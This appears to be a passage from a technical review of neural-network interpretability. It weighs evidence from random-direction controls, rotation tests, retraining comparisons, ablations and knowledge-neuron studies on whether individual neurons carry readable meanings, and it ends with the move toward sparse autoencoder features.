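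### Better neurons, better explainers or stronger activations

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* compares the 1.7% of neurons with good explanations in 2023 with a preliminary estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, the two figures don't measure the same thing, so the difference doesn't necessarily reflect a huge improvement in three years. The 2023 figure is the share of neurons whose activations could be predicted to a fixed standard from a short sentence, while the Qwen3-32B figure is based on judgements about whether a neuron's responses belong together. A neuron can have one main job even if its activations are hard to predict token by token.

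Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Because Bills and colleagues studied the same neurons, the increase from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a looser standard or both.

The main dispute is over how much of the result depends on the standard for a single meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later in training also "do it yourself", which he counts as the growth of a single meaning. He also thinks that unit 55 of InceptionV1, which responds to cats and cars, detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes lower its activation. Olah and colleagues had looked for a shared pattern of this kind and not found one.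 Unlike a list of cats and cars, it can be used to predict new cases. But according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks that Cammarata's essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Better explainers help, but where researchers tested them on the same neurons with the same score, the gains were much smaller than the figures of 1.7% and 90% suggest. NeuronScope's rewriting added at most 0.10, and PRISM's average description of a GPT-2 XL neuron was not meaningfully better than GPT-4's single sentence from 2023. Some of the remaining errors occur because tools analyze the wrong part of the text. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions, until he noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would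 be "boat". The tool had used only the words before the neuron's activation.

The evidence that newer models have more interpretable neurons is mixed. Cammarata's estimates are higher for Qwen3-32B than for GPT-2 XL, but one estimate counts poles and the other counts neurons. PRISM's scores are lower for Llama 3.1 8B than for the older GPT-2 XL. This may be partly because PRISM describes only positive activations, while Llama's neurons have two poles. The softmax linear unit and the sparse models show that architecture can make some difference.

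The choice of activations has a large effect in every study that reports it. In the 2023 project, explanations scored above 0.7 for 5,203 neurons when the test included the strongest excerpts, but the same explanations did so for only 732 when it left them out. Part of that drop is noise, because a neuron that is rarely active may do almost nothing in a handful of random excerpts. But PRISM's descriptions also fit worse at weaker activations, and Tigges and colleagues find that the stronger an activation is, the more precisely they can describe it. Their result on weak activations makes it more reasonable to focus on strong ones than it was in 2023. It doesn't address Nanda's other worry, reported by Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture.

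## Comparing units with random directions and with retrained networks

A good label for a unit proves little if equally good labels would fit almost anything else in the same layer. To check this, a researcher can give every unit in the layer a random weight, add up the weighted activations and treat the sum as another unit's activation. If these sums, called random directions, are as easy to label as the units, the labels are evidence about the layer but not about its individual units. A label can also describe a unit that arose by chance in one training run, so it helps to retrain the network from different random initial weights and look for a matching unit.

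### Random directions that look readable

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared units with random directions in AlexNet and in a network that reads handwritten digits. If φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for image x, they looked for the images that maximise

v · φ(x) = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + …

Whether v was a single unit or a random direction, the images with the highest activation along v had something in common. In the digit network, one unit seemed to respond to straight diagonal strokes, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in the individual units.

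If they were right, every label based on the images that activate a unit most strongly would be in doubt. But their evidence was thin. They judged the images by eye, gave no score and looked only at the top of the activation range. Some of their labels were also very loose, such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" for one unit.

In a digit network, the images that activate almost any direction most strongly will probably look alike. Training tends to give images of the same digit similar activations. One digit will have a higher average along a random direction than the other nine, and it will supply most of the strongest images. The images for the loop at the lower left, for instance, are all 2s. If a direction averages 5 for 2s and 4.5 for 3s, its ten strongest images could easily all be 2s, even though it hardly separates 2s from 3s.

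### Rotating a layer and counting the detectors

Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison with their overlap score, which measures how closely the areas where a unit is active match image regions that people have labelled. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained on scenes. This replaces the units with 256 directions at right angles to one another, each a random mixture of all the units. The number of distinct concepts with at least one detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations reduced the number by less.

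The rotated layer contains the same information, because the next layer can undo the rotation. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked that a network can also learn to use that information. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper ones, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

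The large effect on the detectors is unsurprising. After a random rotation of 256 units, a lamp detector typically adds only about a sixteenth (1/√256) of its activation to each new direction, where it is mixed with activation from the other 255 units.

The same article helps to explain why Szegedy and colleagues found no difference. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most strongly activated the best rotated direction looked highly consistent, but its overlap score over the whole data set was lower than the best unit's, which the top images alone can't reveal. The rotation test is therefore the better evidence, and it favours units. It doesn't show that every labelled unit is meaningful, because about a fifth of the concepts still had a detector after the rotation, so some random mixtures pass the test too.

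How much units stand out also depends on how the network was trained. With batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, AlexNet was slightly more accurate but had clearly fewer detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its layers as it learns, but they didn't test the idea.

Beating random directions is also a fairly weak test, since a researcher can search for good directions. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) did this in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, using an early layer of a ResNet50 that has 256 units. They sorted images into 256 clusters by the activations the images produced, and used each cluster as a direction. A program then scored each direction by the visual similarity of the five images that activated it most, and the clusters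 scored higher than the units. This comparison favours the clusters, because the method groups images that produce similar activations and the score rewards groups of images that look alike. But the clusters also did better in a test of predicting responses, even with less extreme images, so the units are probably not the most interpretable directions in this layer.

### Why the activation function matters

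Suppose that a hidden layer has no activation function. It turns the input x into h = Wx, and the next layer computes y = Vh. Now rotate the hidden layer with a matrix Q, and let Qᵀ be the matrix that rotates it back:

h′ = QWx

y = (VQᵀ)h′ = VQᵀQWx = VWx

The output is the same for every input, so nothing in the task favours the original units over the rotated ones.

Smolensky made this argument in a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). One can describe a network's state by the activation of each unit or by the strength of each pattern of activity across the units. In a linear network, both descriptions follow equations of the same form, so neither is more basic. Smolensky also saw that this equivalence does not hold once the units are nonlinear.

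A layer of two ReLU units shows why. Let the two weighted sums be (1, −1).

| Step | Ordinary layer | Layer rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Rotate | – | (1.41, 0) |
| Apply the ReLU | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| Rotate back | – | (1, −1) |

The ordinary layer turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), while the rotated layer leaves it unchanged. Adjusting the later weights can't compensate for this difference in general, because the two layers discard different information. The ordinary layer also turns (1, −2) into (1, 0), so no later layer can distinguish it from (1, −1). The rotated layer turns (1, −2) into (1.5, −1.5), which is still distinct from (1, −1).

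Bau and colleagues could rotate their layer without changing what the network computes because they applied the rotation after the activation function. Rotating the weighted sums before the ReLU would have changed the computation.

This is why a layer of ReLU units has a privileged basis. But a trained network could still spread a feature over many units if putting it in one has no advantage, so the rotation test is needed to find out whether it did.

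### The running sum in a transformer

In a transformer, the argument applies to the hidden units of the MLP but not to the residual stream, the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. Each layer reads the stream through one matrix of weights and adds its output through another, so one can rotate the stream and adjust all these matrices to match without changing what the model does. In theory, then, none of the numbers in the list (its coordinates) should be special.

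Yet some of these coordinates are unusual. Tim Dettmers had found that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the effect in a language model with 200 million weights and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached extreme values on at least some tokens.

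To measure this without choosing a cut-off, they calculated the kurtosis of the 1,280 numbers for each token:

kurtosis = average of (x − x̄)⁴ / [average of (x − x̄)²]²

The fourth power gives extreme values a lot of weight. If every feature points in a random direction, each adds a little to every coordinate, so the coordinates' values follow a bell curve and the kurtosis is 3. If only one coordinate is nonzero, the kurtosis is almost 1,280. In the trained model, the kurtosis was far above 3 in every plotted layer, but randomly rotating the same activations brought it to almost exactly 3.

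To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues then replaced the model's normalisation step, which treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions, with one that treats all directions alike. The extreme values remained. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models predicted text as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was close to 3. A transformer therefore doesn't need special coordinates in its stream to predict text well, even though training normally produces them.

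They mainly suspected Adam, the method most developers use to update the weights. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which makes all the steps equally large on the first update. If the gradients of two weights are (1, 0.1), Adam moves both equally far, in the direction (1, 1). If we first rotate the two weights by 45°, the gradients become (0.64, 0.78). Adam again moves in the direction (1, 1), but rotating this back gives (1.41, 0), so only the first weight changes. A forum post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that if we rotate a whole network's weights, train it and rotate back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a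 different one.

Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam is responsible, but later evidence supports that explanation. A version of Adam that transforms the gradients with rotations, combined with a change to attention, cut the kurtosis of a model's hidden states from 1,657 to 3.1. If the explanation is right, the special coordinates are a side effect of the training method and needn't carry concepts. For example, a coordinate that is huge for every token would raise the kurtosis without carrying information about the text.

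### Reading concepts from signs

Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims*, makes a much stronger claim for the coordinates of the residual stream, namely that each one carries meaning in its sign and confidence in its size. The method runs every token in a language model's vocabulary through the model on its own and records which coordinates are positive. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or emotions, it then uses 50 example tokens to score every coordinate:

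score = (1 + |p₁ − p₂|) / 2

Here p₁ is the share of the examples where the coordinate is positive, and p₂ is that share for all other tokens. A useless coordinate scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In Qwen 3.5-4B, which has 2,560 coordinates, the best coordinate for a category scored 0.80 on average. Counting how many of a category's good coordinates had the expected sign raised the score to 0.98.

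The score of 0.80 is well above chance, since the best coordinate for a random set of tokens rarely exceeds 0.64. But it is too low to call the coordinate an animal detector. A coordinate that is positive for 90% of animal tokens and 30% of other tokens would score 0.80, and in a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens it would be positive for about 74,000 non-animal tokens.

The score of 0.98 looks like better evidence for the coordinates, but one would expect something similar from random directions. If the angle between two lists of activations is θ, the chance that they have the same sign on a random direction is

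1 − θ/180°

Two tokens whose lists are 60° apart will have matching signs on about 67% of random directions, while unrelated tokens, at 90°, will match on about 50%. With 2,560 directions, chance shifts this share by only about one percentage point. Counting matching signs should therefore separate related tokens from unrelated ones under any rotation of the stream. Nalagatla's controls include untrained models and random sets of tokens but not a random rotation of the trained model's activations, the test Bau and colleagues used. Without that test, the results show that signs preserve much of the information in the stream, but they don't show that its coordinates are special.

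Two other results have the same problem. Nalagatla reports that a trained classifier hardly beats counting signs, and that its weights almost always have the sign predicted from each coordinate alone. This is meant to show that the classifier relies on the coordinates and not on some rotated direction. But a classifier that weights thousands of coordinates is itself a direction, and its weights would probably follow the same rule after a rotation. Nalagatla also found that the MLP's hidden units score about as well as the stream, with 0.82 for the best neuron in Qwen 3.5-4B. There is much more reason to think that neurons form a privileged basis, and there are 9,216 to choose from, so one might have expected them to score clearly higher. Either the stream's coordinates are nearly as good as neurons, or reading only the signs hides the difference.

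The experiments on the model's behaviour suggest that meaning is carried by patterns across many coordinates. Reversing the signs of a category's coordinates while the model generates text makes words from that category much less likely, and reversing the same number of random coordinates has much less effect. Reversing a single coordinate does nothing, and the effect starts only at about 200 to 500 coordinates. The features that Nalagatla found without labels in Qwen 3.5-4B cover about 900 coordinates each, and many coordinates are shared between features. This is a distributed representation as Hinton and colleagues defined it in 1986.

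### Looking for the same unit after retraining

Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not identify matching units in their three NETtalk networks, but they reported no systematic way of looking. ReLU networks offer some hope of finding matches. One can reorder a layer's units, or multiply a unit's activation by a positive number, and adjust the next weights so that the network computes the same function, but one generally can't replace the units with combinations of several units. Two networks that perform the same computation may therefore have the same units in a different order, and one could find the matches by correlating activations.

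When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet three more times from new random weights, each network had a similar number of detectors, but similar counts don't show that the networks detect the same concepts. A unit's label can also change when a network is trained further. After the team trained an object classifier further on scenes, only 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their concept, and one switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

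Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, matched individual units across several copies of an AlexNet-style network trained from different random weights. They ran the same images through all the copies and correlated each unit's activations with those of every unit in the same layer of another copy. They then paired the units in two ways. The looser method matches each unit with its most similar counterpart, even if other units share that match. The stricter method allows each unit at most one partner and maximises the total correlation. A unit that has a good match only under the looser method suggests that one network uses more units than the other for the same kind of feature.

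Some units had close counterparts in the other networks and some had none. Li and colleagues also found small groups of units that covered the same set of directions in two networks even though the individual units differed. In the rotated code for colours and shapes, for example, neither unit has a correlation above 0.71 with the original colour unit or shape unit, yet each pair can be calculated exactly from the other. The invariance claim is right for such groups, because the pattern recurs and the individual units do not, but it is wrong for the closely matched units.

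In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for units that recur across much more varied models, including image classifiers, networks trained without labels and networks that generate images. They compared two units by correlating their activations over many images and all positions within them, so matching units had to respond in the same places. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's closest matches. By this criterion, some units recurred across all the models, including units that respond to particular parts of objects.

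These matches are striking because the models had different designs and different tasks. But two units count as a match if each is the other's closest counterpart, so the most strongly correlated pair in any two networks will always match, however weak the correlation is. Matches across several models at once are less likely to arise by chance. The researchers also used the units to edit generated images in predictable ways, which also suggests that the matches are real. We can't tell from these matches what share of the units in a typical layer recurs across models.

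Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured that share for language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, and their criterion includes random directions as a control. They took five GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting weights and correlated the activations of neurons over 100 million tokens. For each neuron they calculated

excess correlation = average over the other models of (r₁ − r₂)

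where r₁ is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in the other model and r₂ is its highest correlation with any of a set of random mixtures of that model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. A neuron whose best matches averaged 0.8, against 0.2 for the random mixtures, would pass with 0.6.

About 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small passed (roughly 1,500), and just over 1% of those in the larger GPT-2 medium (roughly 1,200). Many had clear labels, such as a particular word, a position in the text or a grammatical role. The random mixtures come from the same layers and have the same chance of matching by luck, so these neurons are good evidence that training sometimes favours particular units and not just the space they span.

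The other 96% to 99% are harder to interpret. A neuron can fail the test because the other models have nothing like it, or because its function is divided differently among their neurons. Suppose three neurons in another model each activate on a separate third of the inputs that activate the original neuron. Its correlation with each would be about 0.58. If its correlation with random mixtures were 0.2, it would fail by a wide margin, even though the whole feature recurs in the other model. The result therefore supports the invariance claim for most neurons in these models only in the sense that few have a one-to-one counterpart.

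## Removing single units to test whether the network uses them

A unit can have a clear label, and even a close counterpart in every retrained network, without affecting the output. Ablation tests whether later layers use the unit's response by fixing the unit at one value for every input, so that its activation carries no information about the input.

### Zero, the average and forced activation

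Suppose an output unit should turn on only for pictures of dogs. It receives input from four hidden units and turns on when the weighted sum of their activations exceeds 2.5. Units A, B and C each have activation 1 for dogs and 0 for other pictures, while unit D has activation 1 for every picture. The outgoing weights are 1 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and 2 for D.

| Change | Sum for a dog | Sum for another picture | Result |
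|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | correct |
| C fixed at 0 | 4 | 2 | correct |
| A fixed at 0 | 3 | 2 | correct |
| A and B fixed at 0 | 2 | 2 | misses dogs |
| A fixed at 1 | 4 | 3 | reports a dog in every picture |
| D fixed at 0 | 2 | 0 | misses dogs |
| D fixed at 1 (its average) | 4 | 2 | correct |

Suppose units A and B both detect dogs, and the network doesn't use unit C. Removing A alone has no effect because B does the same job, and removing C has no effect either. A null result is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use a unit. Forced activation, which switches a unit on when it would normally be off, can reveal a role that this redundancy hides. Forcing A on makes the network report dogs where there are none, while forcing C on changes nothing.

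Damage from removing a unit is weak evidence that the unit represents what the network can no longer recognise. A unit may respond equally to all pictures, yet removing it can stop the network from recognising dogs. If fixing the unit at its average output does no harm, the network needed the unit's constant contribution and not any information about dogs.

Fixing a unit at its average activation can do more damage than fixing it at zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in convolutional networks in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. One possible reason is that a ReLU unit's activation is often zero already. If a unit has an activation of 10 for one picture in ten and 0 for the rest, its average is 1. Fixing it at 1 changes its activation for every picture, while fixing it at 0 changes it for only one in ten.

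### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a network depends most on its selective units. They fixed units at zero and measured how much the error on new images rose in three networks: a small one that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 data set), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. Their selectivity index compares a unit's mean activation for its strongest class with its mean for all other classes. It has the same form as CCMAS, on which the Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet scored 0.92.

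Selective units were no more important than the others. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so less selective units tended to matter more. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them may mislead researchers about how it works.

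The negative correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it is weaker evidence than it looks. In the CIFAR-10 network, selectivity rose from layer to layer while the damage fell, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, they found most of the negative correlation in the early layers and no relationship in the later ones.

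They also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, then removed more and more units in random order. The five networks that did best on new images kept more of their accuracy than the five that did worst. Networks that had to memorise randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on the true labels. Networks that perform well therefore seem to depend less on any one unit, which fits the slow decline of NETtalk when Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged its weights. But this also means that removing one unit from a good network will often have little effect, whatever the unit does.

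### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. If a unit helps recognise only one of 365 scene classes, removing it can halve the network's accuracy on that class but lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. They removed units one at a time from AlexNet and from ResNet18, a more recent design, and measured accuracy on each class separately.

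One unit in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit on its own lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

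With 365 classes, chance alone will make accuracy drop more in some than in others when a unit is removed. The test set has 200 images per class. If removing a unit randomly switched 5% of the answers between right and wrong, the largest drop in any class would be about 5 percentage points, so most of the drops above 10 points are probably real. For the networks trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and only 50 test images per class, the same calculation gives about 10 points, so a single drop of that size is weaker evidence of a real effect.

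For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions by rotating the layer, setting one of the new coordinates to zero and rotating back. Removing a unit usually did more damage to its worst-affected class than removing a random direction. This is better evidence that units are special than the drop in the number of detectors after a rotation, because it concerns how the network uses the units and not only how well they match a list of concepts.

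Selectivity predicted the damage to single classes, but not overall damage. Zhou and colleagues tested whether labels also predict the damage to single classes. They trained a simple classifier to predict which class removing a unit would hurt most, using only the unit's overlap scores from Network Dissection. They trained it on units from three AlexNets, and it was right for 39% of the units in two others that had started from different random weights. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time.

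The two studies therefore agree on the facts but define importance differently. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, again found that interpretable units are not critical to a network's general performance. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units are important to most classes, some to specific classes and some to none.

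Zhou and colleagues also trained an AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, which made the units there more redundant by switching off a random half of them at each training step. Removing a single unit from that layer then reduced accuracy on any class much less than it did without dropout, and Network Dissection found fewer interpretable units. Units in the preceding layer became more important to individual classes. Overall accuracy was only two percentage points lower. How much a unit matters therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained.

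### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that it learned to work with. It can't show whether the network had to learn such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

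A negative α penalises selective units during training, and a positive α rewards them. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting. The table gives results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as at 0 |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every value of α tested, to about 25% at α = 5. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average selectivity of 0.22, and reducing that to about a twentieth lowered accuracy by only two points.

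The penalty could move selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of removing it. In the rotated code for colours and shapes, for example, neither unit is selective but their sum is. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. In most layers this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed.

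These networks are good evidence that image classifiers don't need units that favour one class. They are weaker evidence about readable units in general, because a readable unit can respond to several classes. CIFAR-10 contains six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. A unit that responded equally to all six animals and never to a vehicle would have a clear label, but its selectivity would be only 0.29. These networks also don't show that ordinary networks ignore their selective units, since one network can use units that another has learned to do without.

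Leavitt and Morcos point out that earlier ablation studies produced conflicting results, and they suspect that redundancy among units is the reason. According to their survey, Amjad and colleagues found in 2018 that selectivity seemed unimportant when they removed units one at a time but beneficial when they removed many together. In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues had found in a network trained on product reviews. The results were ambiguous, perhaps because other units carry the same information.

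### Object units in a classifier and an image generator

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed units in groups. They studied VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to name 365 kinds of scene, and focused on the 512 units of its last convolutional layer. For each scene, they removed the units one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal hurt recognition of that scene. They ranked the units on training images and ran the main test on new ones, so that units ranked highly by luck would not inflate the result.

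The four most important units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The middle column of the next table is the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would give 50%. The last column is its accuracy at choosing among all 365 scenes.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
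| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other scenes gave similar results. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

The network recognises ski resorts from a pattern over about 20 units, and no single unit stands for them. The most important of these units represent finer features, such as snow, that also help with other scenes. This is close to what Smolensky's conceptual-level claim predicts, although the pattern is small and its most important units represent features with ordinary names.

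Bau and colleagues then studied a network that generates pictures of churches from random numbers. A tree unit in a classifier responds to a tree already in the picture, but one in a generator is active before the picture exists, so they tested whether its activity causes the tree. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The pictures still looked realistic, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Almost half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also be able to produce trees.

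They also forced 20 door units on at chosen places in the picture. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size and style suited the building. In the sky or on a tree, it produced almost nothing. The label "door" therefore predicts what these units do only when the rest of the network allows a door. Forcing a unit on can fail to produce an effect because of the context, even when the unit's label is right.

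### Two units that carry singular and plural

The clearest case of a network relying on single units comes from Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. To continue "The boy near the cars" correctly, the network has to give "greets" a higher probability than "greet", although the nearest noun is plural. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and counted how often the network gave the correct verb form the higher probability.

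Two units stood out. A dash in the table means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence type | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100% | – | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |

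Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. If the unit for the subject's number is removed, accuracy falls to about chance when a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and verb. On a set of natural sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. Because that test mixes many kinds of sentence, its overall accuracy can hide what a unit does, as overall accuracy can in an image classifier.

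Because damage alone would be weak evidence for the labels, Lakretz and colleagues also examined how the units work. The cell of an LSTM unit updates its stored value at each word:

new value = f × old value + i × candidate

The network calculates the forget gate f and the input gate i, which are both between 0 and 1. The candidate comes from the current word and the network's previous state. If f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its old value whatever the new word is. Both number units store whether the subject is singular or plural and hold that information in roughly this way until the verb. Their outgoing weights push singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions. A third unit, 1150, is active from the subject to the verb, and its unusually strong weights raise the forget gates of both number units and lower their input gates. The labels therefore fit the units' activations, their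 connections and the errors that follow their removal.

Removing any one unit did little harm in easy sentences such as "The boys greet", where the subject and verb are close. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that carry grammatical number over short distances but switch to the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten impaired the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten. The same network thus has a local code for number over long distances and a redundant, more distributed code over short distances, and removing units one at a time reveals only the local code.

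The main findings also held when Lakretz and colleagues retrained the network from different random weights. This counts against the invariance claim, since when one or two units perform a role in one network, one or two units seem to perform it in others as well.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They gave BERT sentences with the answer missing and scored each of its 36,864 MLP neurons by how much it contributed to the right answer:

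score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here w is the neuron's normal activation, P(v) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is v, and P′ is the slope of P. The calculation raises the activation from zero to w and adds up the changes in probability along the way. Since only one neuron changes, the total is P(w) − P(0), the probability lost by setting that neuron to zero.

For each fact, Dai and colleagues used about nine differently worded sentences and kept the neurons that scored highly in most of them. They adjusted the cut-off until the average lay between two and five neurons per fact, so the resulting average of about four is not a finding about the network. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.2 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none.

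When Dai and colleagues set a fact's neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29% on average. Doubling the neurons' activations raised it by 31%. The fall is partly a result of the selection method, because they had chosen the neurons using a score that picks out those whose removal lowers that probability. Other tests are more independent of that selection. The neurons were more active for sentences from the web that contained both parts of a fact than for sentences that contained only the first. When the researchers changed the neurons' outgoing weights to replace one answer with another, the new answer ranked first in 34% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons.

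*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to knowledge that involves images and compares the neurons it identifies with those from an earlier method. Suppressing the earlier method's neurons disturbed other knowledge least, but it also had less effect on the target knowledge.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, object that "knowledge neurons" store patterns of words, not facts. They applied the search used to find these neurons to grammar, and found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used those words, so the neuron's effect is regular and fairly general.

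Niu and colleagues first argue that the effect is too small. Suppressing the neurons reversed the model's choice between a right and a wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases, and in earlier tests, factual edits made with this method succeeded in 2% to 48% of cases. They infer that the rest of the model determines the final choice. But other neurons could carry the same information, as B did in the dog example, so small effects don't show that the suppressed neurons lack it.

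Niu and colleagues' second argument is that the damage doesn't follow the rules of grammar. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often comes before a plural. They take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together. However, BERT's task is to predict likely words, so a neuron that represented plural number perfectly would also make "scattered" more likely before a plural noun. The damage is therefore consistent with the neuron representing either grammatical number or word co-occurrence.

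They also tested ROME, a method that edits the weights of an MLP layer instead of a few neurons' activations. After they used it to make Rome the capital of Canada in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". An edit that changed the person who treats a toothache from "dentist" to "lawyer" had no effect when the question mentioned "tooth pain". These failures are good evidence that the edits changed the model's response to particular words, not a fact it uses wherever relevant. They are less direct evidence about single neurons, because each edit affects many neurons and leaves any other copy of the fact in place.

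## Small groups of neurons that carry out a computation

Removing one neuron from a language model often changes little because other neurons do the same job. Researchers can get around this by finding a small group of neurons that together carry out one step of a computation, then removing or keeping the whole group. Several studies from 2026 report such groups, after a period when many researchers had stopped studying neurons.

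### Why researchers left neurons

Many researchers switched to dictionary features because these seemed much easier to read. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 MLP neurons of a small one-layer transformer. A member of the team scored neurons and features without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole activation range. A score above 8 meant roughly "quite interpretable". The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented, while the median for stretches of a feature's range was 12. In another test, the language model Claude used an explanation of a neuron or feature to predict whether that neuron or feature would make a given word more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

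Bricken and colleagues had also tried to train models whose neurons would be readable from the start, but they gave up because training can favour neurons that respond to more than one feature. An example is a layer with one on-off neuron and four features, A to D, which are equally common, never occur together and each predict a different next word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the average error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

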